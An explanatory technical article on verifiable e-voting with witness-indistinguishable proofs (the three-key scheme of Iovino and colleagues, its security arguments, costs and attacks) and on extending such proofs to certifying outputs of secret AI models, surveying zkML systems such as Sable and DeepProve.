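The preprint starts with a simpler scheme, without Z or ballot proofs, in which a dishonest voter can encrypt yes under key 1 and no under key 2. The two tallies then differ, and an honest authority has to report an error. VerifyTally must therefore accept errors, so a dishonest authority can claim one whenever it dislikes the result. In the full scheme, an honest authority encounters an error only if all the ballots are invalid or missing, and VerifyTally rejects an error in every other case.

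### Why two tallies cannot both pass

Suppose a dishonest authority could publish two different tallies for the same ballots, each with an accepted proof. Each proof relies on two of the three keys, so the two proofs must share at least one key. By perfect soundness, both tallies correctly count the votes encrypted under the shared key. That key has only one decryption key, so the ballots decrypt to the same votes in both cases, and the two tallies must be equal.

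Honest voters can also be sure their votes count correctly. Their ballots contain the same vote under all three keys, and the authority has proved that it properly generated the two keys it used, so both give the right vote.

Neither argument uses Z. The authority never proves that Z contains 1, so a dishonest authority could commit to 0, which would let its accomplices post ballots whose ciphertexts don't all encrypt the same vote. Even then, only one tally can pass verification. Iovino and colleagues note that their proof of verifiability would hold even if the commitment scheme were completely insecure. The proof also requires no assumption about the authority's computing power.

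### A yes/no vote with three voters

Suppose Ana and Chloe vote yes (1) and Ben votes no (0). Their ballots contain these votes:

| | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chloe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The authority publishes the total 2 and proves it from the first two columns. To prove a total of 1, it would need two columns that add up to 1, and there are none.

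Now suppose the authority has dishonestly committed to 0 and Chloe is its accomplice. She posts a ballot with the votes 1, 1 and 0, which changes the totals to 2, 2 and 1. The authority can still prove 2, but not 1, because only one column has that total. Among three totals, at most one value can appear twice. If Ana also joins and posts 1, 0 and 0, the totals become 2, 1 and 0, and the authority cannot prove any result. The conspirators can ruin the election this way, but they cannot choose between two outcomes after the voting.

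### Changing the votes without anyone noticing

Iovino and colleagues define privacy with a game. The adversary names two lists of votes for the honest voters and may add ballots of its own. It receives honest ballots made from one of the lists, along with the tally and its proof, and guesses which list was used. Both lists must give the same tally whatever the adversary's own ballots contain, since otherwise the tally would reveal the list.

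For the three voters, list A could be yes, no, yes and list B could be no, yes, yes. Both give a total of 2. The privacy argument changes the ballots from A to B in small steps, and an efficient observer cannot notice any single step.

The security argument first switches Z to a commitment to 0, as in the OR technique. The random number used to create Z is then a witness for every ballot's proof, so the three ciphertexts in an honest ballot no longer have to agree. The adversary does not have this number. If it could still post an accepted ballot with disagreeing ciphertexts, someone with the decryption keys could conclude that Z contains 0, since no such ballot exists when Z contains 1. This would break the commitment, which is supposed to hide its contents.

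The remaining steps change one column at a time:

| Step | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 | Keys in the tally proof | Why nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | 1 and 2 | start |
| 2 | A | A | B | 1 and 2 | encryption under key 3 |
| 3 | A | A | B | 1 and 3 | witness indistinguishability |
| 4 | A | B | B | 1 and 3 | encryption under key 2 |
| 5 | A | B | B | 2 and 3 | witness indistinguishability |
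| 6 | B | B | B | 2 and 3 | encryption under key 1 |
| 7 | B | B | B | 1 and 2 | witness indistinguishability |

In step 2, the third ciphertext in each honest ballot changes from the A vote to the B vote, one ballot at a time. Anyone who could detect the change could be used to break the encryption under key 3, because an attacker could produce the tally proof and everything else in the election without that key's secret. Step 3 changes which pair of keys the tally proof uses. Both pairs are valid witnesses because the two lists give the same total. The proof no longer uses key 2's secret, so the ciphertexts under key 2 can change next, and the remaining steps continue in the same way. After step 7, Z becomes a commitment to 1 again.

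With the building blocks above, the whole chain depends only on the Decision Linear assumption. For sums and similar tallies, it also implies a simulation-based guarantee. Someone who knew only the total could invent votes that add up to it and produce election records that nobody could feasibly distinguish from the real ones.

### The cost of a referendum

To use the 2006 NIWI directly, the authority would have to write decryption and counting as a circuit, and Iovino and colleagues admit that the performance might be prohibitive. In the later version they add a more efficient design for referendums, based on Groth–Sahai proofs. They remove the shared string with the double proof from the 2006 construction. The costs for N ballots are:

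| | Cost |
|---|---|
| Public key | 12 group elements |
| One ballot | 670 group elements |
| Tally proof | 139 + 1,836 × N group elements |
| Checking one ballot | 2,130 evaluations of the bilinear map |
| Checking the tally proof | 414 + 6,264 × N evaluations |

The circuit version uses 30 elements per gate, so 1,836 elements would cover only about 61 gates, far too few to decrypt a vote. Each ballot still adds more to the tally proof than its own length. The proof must include equations for all three pairs of keys to hide which pair the authority used, which amounts to six decryptions per ballot.

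At 200 bytes per element, a single ballot is 134 kilobytes. With a million voters, the ballots would total 134 gigabytes and the tally proof about 367 gigabytes. A full check would need 8.4 billion evaluations of the bilinear map. At a millisecond each, these would take one processor core 97 days, or a thousand cores a little over two hours. That is feasible for a newspaper or a political party but not for an ordinary voter with a laptop.

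Iovino and colleagues consider the design practical, although they count operations and do not report running times. They would like the work of checking to grow more slowly than the number of voters. They suggest a succinct argument, whose proofs are much shorter than the computation being checked, as one possibility, but the verifiability would then be only computational.

### What the guarantee leaves out

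The authority holds the decryption keys and can read every vote, so voters have to trust it to keep their votes secret. Iovino and colleagues sketch a version with several authorities that keeps votes secret as long as one of them is honest. With two authorities, a yes voter picks a random number from a huge range, say 5,821, and encrypts it for one authority and −5,820 for the other. Neither number reveals the vote on its own, and the two add up to 1. Each authority publishes the sum of the numbers it received, with a proof, and the two sums add up to the result. The authorities never need to communicate.

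This version gives up perfect verifiability. Its proofs have an extra branch, which a cheating authority could use if it had committed to the voters' exact ballots before voting began. An honest voter's ballot contains fresh random numbers, so the authority has a negligible chance of guessing it. A false tally is possible, but extremely unlikely as long as at least one voter is honest.

The definition also assumes that every ballot comes from the voter whose number it carries. Digital signatures could enforce this, but someone with unlimited computing power could forge them, so a correct count might still include votes from impostors. The definition does not cover the voter's device either. If Ana chooses yes and her infected phone encrypts no, the ballot is valid and the authority will correctly count a no. The privacy definition also does not cover attackers who copy another voter's ballot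 to learn something about that vote from the result.

Another problem is vote buying. A voter who keeps the random numbers used to encrypt their ballot can prove their vote by giving them to a buyer, who recomputes the ciphertexts and compares them with the ballot on the board. A system that prevents this is *receipt-free*. Iovino and colleagues think that perfect verifiability is probably incompatible with receipt-freeness, but that verifiability with a tiny chance of error might not be.

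*Unconditional Individual Verifiability with Receipt Freeness via Post-Cast Isolation* (Erdmanis, 2025) aims to combine receipt-freeness with unconditional individual verifiability. After voting, each voter enters a challenge into a "voting calculator" and gets a tracker that locates their vote on a public list. The calculator must stay isolated from when the vote is cast until this check. The design uses perfectly hiding commitments to protect votes in the long term, whereas in the three-key scheme, anyone who breaks the Decision Linear assumption can read old ballots.

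### Why the keys can serve only once

The argument about shared keys applies to one election at a time. If the authority reuses its public key and voters can repost their old ballots, a dishonest Z can make the results inconsistent.

To illustrate the danger, Iovino and colleagues describe two elections with two voters each. The same malformed ballot appears in both, and the totals are 2 and 0, so the ballot must have counted as a yes in one and a no in the other. Their definition allows this, but the three-key design rules out this particular pair of totals because the two tally proofs would share a key, and the ballot has only one vote under that key.

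With two malformed ballots, the design does become inconsistent. Let P contain the votes 1, 1 and 0 under the three keys, and let Q contain 0, 1 and 1:

| Ballots in the election | Totals under keys 1, 2, 3 | Total the authority can prove |
|---|---|---|
| P and an honest no | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Q and an honest no | 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| P and Q | 1, 2, 1 | 1 |

In the first two elections, P and Q each count as a yes. Together they should give 2, but the authority can prove only 1, so at least one of them no longer counts as a yes. The definition allows this because it requires only that each result be possible when its election is considered alone.

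Such ballots can pass only if the authority has put 0 into Z. An outsider cannot check whether it has, so the safe rule is to use a fresh public key for every election.

### Everyone must see the same ballots

Only one tally can pass verification for a given list of ballots. However, a dishonest bulletin board could show different lists to different people, and the authority could then produce a valid proof for each list. The 2016 preprint claimed universal verifiability without any trust assumptions, but the later version claims only individual verifiability unless the board is trustworthy.

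*Verifiable E-Voting with a Trustless Bulletin Board* (Rausch, Huber and Küsters, 2025) describes how a board and the officials who count the votes could exploit this gap. Three voters, A, B and C, want candidate X to win, and two others, D and E, want Y. The board shows A a list of eligible voters containing only A, D and E. It shows B a list with B, D and E, and everyone else a list with C, D and E. Each voter finds their own ballot in the count and sees a valid proof of the result. They all agree that Y has won by two votes to one, although X should have won by three to two.

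Announcing the result on television would not expose this attack, because everybody already agrees on the winner. A common remedy is to run the board on several servers and trust that enough of them are honest. Rausch and colleagues instead use an *accountable* board. If it misbehaves, it leaves cryptographic evidence that identifies a culprit. One such board, FabricBB, already exists. As long as nobody has found evidence against it, any two honest readers see consistent records, although one record may be longer than the other.

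A simple voting system called ABBOVE can run on top of any board of this kind. Anyone who checks an election rejects the result if there is evidence against the board, the result cannot be recomputed from the published data, or a voter has filed a properly signed complaint. Complaints are necessary because only the voter knows whether a missing ballot means abstention or foul play. They must go through a reliable channel outside the board, since a dishonest board could suppress them.

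If each voter checks their ballot with probability p, the chance that more than k manipulated votes go undetected is at most (1 − p)^(k+1), plus a negligible chance that someone breaks the cryptography. When one voter in ten checks, that bound is about 31% for more than 10 manipulated votes, 0.5% for more than 50, and 0.0024% for more than 100.

ABBOVE needs no trusted board, but its soundness is only computational. Voters also have to trust the authority that sets the election's parameters and the infrastructure that links signature keys to people. Voters using the three-key scheme also have to rely on somebody noticing a dropped ballot, because the scheme's perfect guarantee covers only the ballots on the board.

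A dishonest board can also violate a voter's secrecy by dropping every other ballot, because the published tally then shows only that person's vote. No proof about the tally prevents this, so Rausch and colleagues prove privacy only against adversaries who avoid the risk of detection.

### Related schemes

*Verifiable Functional Encryption* (Badrinarayanan, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) introduced the idea of giving the prover spare keys to create extra witnesses. In *functional encryption*, a key reveals only a chosen function of the encrypted data. For example, a bank could encrypt its transaction records and give an auditor a key that reveals only what the audit requires. The usual definitions protect the bank's customers from a curious auditor but do not protect the auditor from a dishonest bank, which might supply a faulty key or malformed ciphertexts. The paper also requires the output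 to be correct even if the bank is dishonest, and anyone can check the keys and ciphertexts.

Their task is harder in one respect, because the auditor receives a key and the bank has to prove that the key is sound. The election authority keeps its keys and proves only the tally. Their privacy proof also works only against adversaries who choose a target before seeing the public key, a restriction the three-key election does not need. Iovino and colleagues think a multi-input version of functional encryption would plausibly give a verifiable election directly, but they did not check this, and it would require indistinguishability obfuscation.

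The stronger, simulation-based form of privacy is impossible for verifiable functional encryption in general. Suzuki, Emura and colleagues (2020) achieve it in *Verifiable Functional Encryption using Intel SGX* by using a protected area inside Intel's processors, so users have to trust the hardware.

*End-to-End Verifiable Elections in the Standard Model* (Kiayias, Zacharias and Zhang, 2015) presented a voting system, DEMOS, a year before the three-key scheme. DEMOS needs neither a shared string nor a random oracle, and its verifiability holds against unlimited computing power. The voters supply the randomness for the verifier's questions. If some of them are dishonest, part of that randomness is predictable, so a false tally has a small chance of passing. That chance depends on the number of honest voters, and the three-key scheme reduces it to zero.

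DEMOS guarantees more in other respects. Its definition of verifiability covers eligibility and corrupted voting devices, and its definition of privacy includes receipt-freeness, although this requires untappable channels between voters and the authority. An outsider checking the election needs receipts from voters as well as the data on the board, so the 2016 preprint said that DEMOS lacked universal verifiability. The later version drops this criticism and says that the receipts are for the end-to-end check and that universal verifiability alone would not require them.

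DEMOS also had a "huge performance and storage penalty," according to *DEMOS-2*, which its inventors published later in 2015. *DEMOS-2* presents a faster system that uses Groth–Sahai proofs, but this system is verifiable only against cheaters with limited computing power.

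## Applying the same guarantee to a secret AI model

Like the election authority, an AI provider holds secret data and has to prove what a public computation gives on that data. Nobody appears to have published a way of using NIWIs for this. The many systems that *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) cites, such as zkCNN, ZEN and Mystique, aim for zero-knowledge instead. The designs and estimates below are therefore extrapolations from work on other problems, except where a source is cited.

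### The exact claim

In symbols, with M for the public program and c for the published commitment, the provider claims:

There are weights W and a random value r such that c = Com(W; r) and M(W, x) = y.

The program M must specify every detail of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a neural network as a graph of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of earlier neurons by its weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. This description doesn't specify how the machine rounds or the order in which it adds. A machine that keeps three significant digits gets 100 from 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 if it adds from the left, and 101 if it adds from the right. Such a small difference can change which word a language model picks, so a proof about M establishes nothing about hardware that rounds differently.

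*Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) writes such claims more briefly: there is a secret w for which C(x, w) = y, where C is a circuit. If w stands for the weights and nothing else restricts it, this is true for almost any y. Many networks add a constant to each output neuron, so a provider could set the other weights in the last layer to 0 and choose constants that produce y. The claim therefore needs the commitment c to tie w to particular weights, and the provider has to choose what kind of commitment to use.

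### A short digest makes the claim nearly empty

Suppose the model has 8 billion weights of 8 bits each, so W is a file of 64 billion bits, or 8 gigabytes. If c is a 256-bit digest, so many files share it that the claim is almost certainly true even for a wrong answer, and perfect soundness does not help. Even if only one file in 10^1,000 gives that answer, about 2^63,999,996,422 files with the right digest still give it.

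Secrecy, by contrast, is very strong here. The alphabetically first file that has digest c and gives y on x depends only on c, x and y, so it contains nothing else about the provider's weights. Groth and colleagues define witness indistinguishability for adversaries with arbitrary advice built into their programs, which covers pairs of files that nobody could find in practice. A proof made from the real weights therefore looks just like one made from that first file.

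An argument of knowledge, such as the version of the 2006 construction with about 60 group elements per gate, gives the claim some meaning again. It shows that the provider *knows* a file with digest c that produces y. If two answers came from different files, an extractor could recover both files, which would be a collision in the hash function. So all the answers must come from one file unless the provider can find collisions. This guarantee is only computational, because it depends on the hash function and on a strong assumption about exponents.

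### A perfectly binding commitment can leave one witness

To be certain about the answer, an outsider needs a perfectly binding commitment, which has to be at least as long as W. *Using Fully Homomorphic Hybrid Encryption to Minimize Non-interative Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, by Gentry, Groth and colleagues, gives an encryption technique that comes close to this minimum. The provider stretches a random 128-bit seed into 64 billion pseudorandom bits and flips each bit of W where the corresponding pseudorandom bit is 1. It publishes the resulting 8-gigabyte file with a perfectly binding commitment to the seed. Because the commitment fits only one seed, the file can be decrypted to only one W.

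An accepted proof now shows that the committed weights produce y. But every witness contains the same W, so a proof could reveal all of W and still be witness-indistinguishable.

Creating more witnesses may not keep the weights secret. For example, a small network with two hidden neurons computes 3 × max(0, 2x) + 5 × max(0, x − 1). Swapping the neurons gives a different weight file for the same function, and for x = 4 both files give 24 + 15 = 39. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000! possible orders, a 2,568-digit number. The provider could commit to W in two different orders and prove that at least one of the committed files gives y. A witness-indistinguishable proof would hide which order the prover used, but it could still include a list of all the neurons sorted by size, because that list is the same for both files. A thief could then run the sorted model and get the same outputs as the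 original.

The witnesses therefore have to differ in whatever the provider wants to hide. Ilango's effectively zero-knowledge proofs would protect the witness even if only one existed, but they need tautologies that nobody has proved suitable.

### Three encrypted copies of the weights

The election scheme of Iovino and colleagues suggests a way to create more useful witnesses:

1. The provider publishes three encryption keys and a copy of W encrypted under each.
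2. For each answer, it makes a NIWI proof that it properly generated two of the three keys and the copies under them, and that both copies give y on x.
3. Anyone can check the proof against the three encrypted copies.

Any two proofs about the same question share a copy, so the provider cannot prove two different answers to it. To show that the weights stay secret, we replace W with another file W′ in one copy at a time, always in the copy that the proofs are not using. Just as the two lists of votes had to give the same total, W and W′ must give the same answer to every question customers ask, or the replacement could be noticed, so the scheme can hide only differences that the answers do not reveal.

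If a model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from 128,000 possibilities, each token reveals at most 17 bits, so it takes nearly 4 billion tokens to convey as much information as W contains. A typical set of answers with far fewer tokens is consistent with a huge number of possible files. A service with a million users who each receive 1,000 tokens a day would produce 4 billion tokens in four days. After that, someone who had collected all the answers might have enough information to determine W, apart from details such as the order of the neurons. Working out W could still be infeasible, but the guarantee would no longer rule out a proof that reveals it.

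Iovino and colleagues prove their stronger, simulation-based form of privacy only for tallies that can be run backwards, from a total to a list of votes. For a model, this would mean constructing weights that produce a given list of answers. This is feasible for a short list, since a large network can memorise it. However, the provider must publish its copies before customers choose their questions, so a simulator would have to construct the weights without knowing what answers they must produce.

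### Answers that no single model gives

An election key serves only once, but the provider's three copies would have to serve for millions of questions. Each question is also a different function of the same committed data, and Iovino and colleagues expected reuse to cause further problems when the function changes. Suppose a dishonest provider encrypts three different models, and a customer asks about someone who has applied for a benefit:

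| Question | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Answer the provider can prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the applicant's income low enough? | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Has the applicant lived here long enough? | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Does the applicant meet both conditions? | yes | no | no | no |

Each copy is consistent, but the three proved answers contradict each other, and no copy gives all three. The proofs show that for each question, some committed file gives the published answer, but a customer would want to know that the same file does so for every question. Iovino and colleagues outline a similar, stronger version of their own definition, which would fix the vote in a ballot across several elections, and acknowledge that their scheme would not satisfy it.

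The provider still can't make up an answer after seeing the question, because the three copies determine in advance which answer, if any, it can prove. But an auditor who has examined only copy 1 knows nothing for certain about answers proved from copies 2 and 3. An auditor who opens two copies and finds them identical doesn't have this problem, because every pair of copies includes at least one of those two.

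In the election, every ballot came with a proof that either its three ciphertexts agreed or Z was a commitment to 0. A similar proof about the three copies would be worthless, because the provider would choose Z and could make it a commitment to 0.

Adding copies prevents contradictions only for a limited number of answers. If there are n copies and each proof uses all but one of them, any n − 1 answers have a copy in common. To cover a million answers, the provider would need a million and one copies, which take up 8 petabytes. Committing in advance to one pair of copies for every proof would also prevent contradictions, but the secrecy argument would fail because it depends on switching between pairs, and only one pair could serve as a witness.

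### Making the commitment part of the proof

Unlike an election authority, the provider makes claims about its own data. Voters had to encrypt their votes under the authority's keys, but the provider can commit to W with the same commitments that the 2006 construction uses for the wires of a circuit. All its proofs then become parts of one long NIWI proof, which it publishes in instalments:

1. When it releases the model, the provider publishes two related sets of parameters, (u, v, w) and (u, v, wg), and commits to every bit of W under both.
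2. For each question, it commits to the other wires of the computation under both sets and proves that every gate is correct.

At least one set of commitments is binding, and that set permanently fixes a single file. Every later proof shows that this file gives the published answer, so the same file gives all the published answers, however much computing power the provider has. If a dishonest provider makes both sets binding and commits to two different files, both files must give every published answer.

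The statement is now only that some file gives all the published answers, with no reference to the commitment. Until those answers determine the model, this statement has many very different witnesses. The hybrids from the 2006 construction then work as before, with W and W′ as the two witnesses. W and W′ must still agree on every question asked, so this design hides no more than the three copies do. The argument appears to work even when customers choose their questions after seeing the commitments, but it is a sketch, not a full security proof.

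### The cost of proving every gate

The size of the proof is a more serious obstacle. A model with 8 billion weights performs about 8 billion multiplications per token and adds each product to a running total. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes about 600 NAND gates, and adding the product to a 28-bit total takes about 250 more. A rough estimate for one token is:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiplications with addition | 8 billion |
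| NAND gates, at 850 for each | 6.8 trillion |
| Group elements, at 30 per gate | 204 trillion |
| Size of the proof, at 48 bytes per element | about 10 petabytes |

An element takes 48 bytes on some compact modern curves, which is low for the kind of group the 2006 construction needs. At 200 bytes per element, the proof for one token would be about 41 petabytes. Even at 48 bytes, a 500-token answer would need about 5 exabytes. Checking one token would take a single processor core about 15,500 years, assuming 72 evaluations of the bilinear map per gate at a millisecond each.

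This estimate counts only the multiplications and additions. A provider that used a digest as its commitment would also have to prove that W has that digest. SHA-256, a common hash function, needs roughly half a million NAND gates for every 64 bytes, or about 60 trillion gates for 8 gigabytes. That is nine times as many as the model uses for a token.

Groth and Sahai's equations make these numbers much smaller, because most of a model's work consists of dot products, which are sums of weights multiplied by earlier results. A dot product of any length is a single equation and adds 9 elements to the proof, including the commitment to its result. A typical model with 8 billion weights computes about 1.5 million dot products per token, which need 13.5 million elements. Making the proof twice to avoid a shared string, as Iovino and colleagues do for referendums, brings the total to 1.3 gigabytes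 per token.

Other steps fit this form less well. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* points out that arithmetic circuits do not naturally support functions such as max(0, x), which many networks apply to each sum. For these functions, and for rounding results back to 8 bits, the prover must return to single bits, at 9 elements per bit. With 32 bits for every dot product, the proof for one token grows to about 44 gigabytes. The provider would also need to publish about 60 terabytes once to commit to the weights and prove that each fits in 8 bits.

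The proof is 44 gigabytes, more than 200,000 times smaller than the gate-by-gate version, but checking it is still slow. A straightforward verifier has to evaluate the bilinear map at least once for every multiplication, since each involves a different pair of commitments. At a millisecond each, 8 billion evaluations would take one core three months.

### Limits on short proofs

Complexity theory restricts how short a perfectly sound proof can be. Suppose that true statements of some kind always had proofs of at most 40 bits. Anyone could then decide whether a statement was true by running the verifier on all of the roughly 2 trillion possible strings. The verifier would accept at least one string if the statement was true and none if it was false. If the underlying problem is hard, no such proof system can exist.

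Goldreich and Håstad (1997) extended this reasoning to interactive proofs with statistical soundness in *On the Complexity of Interactive Proof with Bounded Communication*. They represent all possible conversations as a tree and calculate the verifier's chance of accepting at each point, working back from the ends of the branches. They take the highest chance among the branches when it is the prover's turn, and the average when it is the verifier's. The value at the root is the best chance any prover has of making the verifier accept, which is at least 2/3 for a true statement and at most 1/3 for a false one.

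If the two parties exchange at most b bits in total, the tree has at most about 2^(b+1) partial conversations. The verifier may toss many more coins than that, but Goldreich and Håstad show that a random sample of its coin tosses is enough to estimate the value at the root. A program can therefore decide the statement in time that grows exponentially with b but only polynomially with the length of the statement. If b grew no faster than the logarithm of that length, the program would be efficient. If b grew like a power of the logarithm, the program would still be much faster than researchers believe possible for the hardest problems in NP.

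Their result is weaker when only the prover's messages have to be short. Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson (2002) strengthened it in *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover*. Suppose the verifier always accepts true statements from an honest prover, as it does with a NIWI, and the prover sends at most b bits. Then every false statement has a certificate of its falsity that anyone can check in time proportional to 2^b times some polynomial. If b were logarithmic for the hardest problems in NP, all false NP statements would have short, checkable certificates, which most complexity theorists doubt. Goldreich and colleagues conclude that for these problems one cannot expect a prover to send much less than an ordinary witness.

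Arguments avoid these limits because false statements may also have accepted strings, so trying every string no longer separates true statements from false ones. Kilian showed in 1992 that, given a sufficiently strong hash function, every NP statement has an interactive argument whose length grows only like a power of the logarithm. Jin, Kalai and colleagues (2024) constructed candidates for short one-message arguments with a transparent setup. They proved that one candidate is sound against cheaters who must choose the false statement before seeing the shared string, provided that any suitable scheme with the same proof length exists.

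### Short proofs from computing on encrypted weights

The limits concern the length of the witness, which can be short even when the computation is very long. Gentry and colleagues exploit this with *fully homomorphic encryption*, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without the key and get an encrypted result. Their prover encrypts the witness with a pseudorandom string, as described above for W, and encrypts the string's seed homomorphically. The verifier then runs a program on the encrypted seed that recovers and tests the witness under encryption, producing an encrypted bit. The prover only has to prove that the keys and the encrypted seed are correctly formed and that the bit is 1. The whole proof is as long as the witness plus an overhead that does not grow with the circuit. It is perfectly sound if the proof system used for the last step is.

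The AI provider can include the encrypted weights in the public commitment, which leaves only the 128-bit seed as the secret. The provider would publish the 8-gigabyte file and the encrypted seed once. For each question, anyone could run the model on the encrypted weights, and the provider would prove that the encrypted result decrypts to y. The length of this proof would depend on the length of y but not on the number of weights. Perfect soundness therefore doesn't require 10 petabytes, which is the proof size when the provider proves every gate.

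However, if computing a gate on encrypted bits takes 10 milliseconds, the verifier would need more than 2,000 years on a single core to compute the 6.8 trillion gates for one token, not counting the gates that decrypt the weights.

Gentry and colleagues prove their result for one-message proofs with a shared string. They also mention interactive proofs of about the same length that need no setup, but the provider would have to convince each outsider separately. If the provider replaced the final proof with a NIWI to avoid the shared string, the seed would again be the same in every witness. Three encrypted copies with separate homomorphic keys would solve that, but they would allow the contradictory answers about the benefit applicant. Committing to W inside one long proof rules out such contradictions, but the proof then has to cover every step of the computation.

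### When the weights are public

None of this is necessary if the provider publishes W, because anyone can then rerun the model with the same rounding rules and random seed and be certain of the output. An ordinary laptop can produce a token from the 8-billion-weight model in about a second or less.

A proof about a public model therefore mainly saves work, especially when the model is too large for most outsiders to run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* presents a framework for checks meant to be efficient even for large models. The framework builds on research into measuring the similarity of two networks, either by what they output or by what happens inside them. It relates soundness to properties of the network itself and uses *vector commitments*, which fix a long list of values and let the prover open single entries.

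## Proof systems that exist for AI computations

The systems developers have built for AI models are arguments, so a provider with enough computing power could forge their proofs. The advantage is smaller proofs. A proof about thousands of tokens takes up megabytes, while the perfectly sound constructions would need many terabytes. Most recent systems combine whole-number arithmetic, the sumcheck protocol for matrix multiplication, lookup tables for everything else, and a commitment to the weights.

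### Replacing decimals with whole numbers

Proof systems calculate with remainders after division by a large prime p, so the prover must first convert the model's decimals to whole numbers. In *fixed-point arithmetic*, the prover multiplies every number by a fixed scale, such as 256, and rounds the result. A weight of 0.75 becomes 192 and an input of 1.5 becomes 384. Their product is 73,728, and dividing by 256 gives 288, which represents 1.125.

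Remainders can hide errors that a cheater could exploit. If p were 101, for example, 60 + 60 would come out as 19. *Sable* uses p = 2,130,706,433. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach about 537 million, which fits, but other totals in a large model come closer to the limit. *Sable* therefore attaches bounds to every equation, so that one that holds for remainders also holds for whole numbers. Older systems use primes of about 256 bits, which are far larger than these totals but make every multiplication slower.

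The conversion also changes the model. The whole-number version of the 32-billion-weight model Qwen2.5-32B predicts a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions in a standard test text. *Sable* reports that the whole-number versions of two newer models score within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The proof covers only the whole-number version, so the provider has to serve that version.

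### Checking a matrix product with sumcheck

Most of the computation in a forward pass (one run of the model from input to output) is matrix multiplication. Suppose a layer multiplies an input matrix A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by a weight matrix B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

Number the rows and columns 0 and 1. The entry in row s and column t is 1 + 2s + t for A, 5 + 2s + t for B, and 19 + 24s + 3t + 4st for C. These formulas also have values outside the matrices, for example at row 2 and column 3. The prover can convince a verifier that C is correct as follows:

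1. The prover sends C. The verifier picks a random position, say row 2 and column 3, where the formula for C gives 100.
2. By the rule for multiplying matrices, 100 must be the sum of A(2, k) × B(k, 3) for k = 0 and k = 1. The prover sends this product as a polynomial in k, which is g(k) = (5 + k)(8 + 2k) = 40 + 18k + 2k².
3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
4. The verifier picks a random k, say 4, where g gives 144. The prover supplies A(2, 4) = 9 and B(4, 3) = 16, and the verifier checks that 9 × 16 = 144.

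If the prover changes the 19 in C to 20, the formula for C gives 102 at row 2 and column 3, and the values of the true g no longer sum to that number. The prover then has to send a different polynomial, which can agree with g at no more than two values of k. With *Sable*'s prime, the prover's chance of escaping detection is at most about one in 530 million. The verifier reduces this chance further by drawing its random numbers from a larger set, with about 2^124 elements.

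For larger matrices, the protocol writes k in binary and removes one digit per round, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. The prover's extra work grows with the number of entries in the matrices. Two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices have about 17 million entries each, whereas multiplying them the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications.

The check ends with one claim about A and one about B. Since A came from the previous layer, the prover must next prove that A(2, 4) = 9, and so on back to the input. The claim about B concerns the secret weights, so it has to be checked against the commitment.

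### Lookup tables for everything else

Rounding, exponentials, square roots and some other steps are hard to express as additions and multiplications. For these, the system has a public table of permitted inputs and their outputs, and the prover shows that every input-output pair it used is in the table. Wang uses tables with 65,536 rows and measures almost no loss in the model's ability to predict text.

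A common method, LogUp, compares two sums of fractions. Suppose the table contains 3, 4 and 5, and the prover looked up 3 twice and 5 once. For every X that avoids a division by zero,

1/(X − 3) + 1/(X − 3) + 1/(X − 5) = 2/(X − 3) + 0/(X − 4) + 1/(X − 5).

The left side has a fraction for each lookup, and the right side has one for each row of the table, with the number of times that row was looked up as its numerator. If the prover had used the value 6, the left side would contain 1/(X − 6) with no matching term on the right, and the two sides would almost certainly differ at a random X. To look up an input-output pair, the system first combines the two into a single number using another random number.

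But in arithmetic with remainders modulo p, a false value such as 6 disappears if it occurs exactly p times, because p/(X − 6) is 0. A sequence of 16,384 tokens in Qwen2.5-32B needs about 700 billion lookups, far more than p, so *Sable* divides them into chunks of at most about a billion.

### Committing to the weights

The provider publishes a *polynomial commitment* to the weights when it releases the model. This lets the provider later prove the value of a formula at one position, such as B(4, 3) = 16, without sending the whole matrix.

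Some systems build the commitment from points on an elliptic curve, much like the perfectly hiding commitment 5^m × 10^r. Their proofs can be very short, but anyone who can compute discrete logarithms can forge them. Other systems use hash functions. The prover encodes the weights so that changing one of them changes many entries of the encoded list. It then builds a *Merkle tree* by hashing neighbouring entries together, then neighbouring hashes, until a single hash remains. The verifier inspects a random selection of entries. These proofs are longer, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes hash-based systems as plausibly secure against quantum computers.

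Finally, the Fiat-Shamir transform reduces the proof to one message, with the risks that the attack on GKR exposed.

### From GPT-2 to models with hundreds of billions of weights

In 2024, zkLLM took about 13 minutes to prove a pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion weights. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reduced the time for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, to under 25 seconds. Xia and colleagues list this result as 21.8 seconds on a server without a graphics processor (GPU).

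A language model processes all the earlier tokens to generate each new one, so proving every step separately would repeat most of the work. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh et al., 2026) certifies the finished sequence instead. A single pass over the prompt and reply gives the model's prediction at every position, so the prover only has to show that these predictions match the tokens in the reply. With the work spread over several machines, the system proves 1,855 tokens per minute.

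*OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides models into standard operations, each with its own short proof, so the same parts can be reused in different models. Wang divides the model by layers and links the proofs with a chain of hashes, which lets many machines work in parallel. The proofs for a 12-layer model total about 83 kilobytes. However, Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128, and GPT-2 has a width of 768. Wang projects that at GPT-2's width, all 12 layers would take 14 minutes in sequence on one GPU, or about 2 minutes on 12 GPUs.

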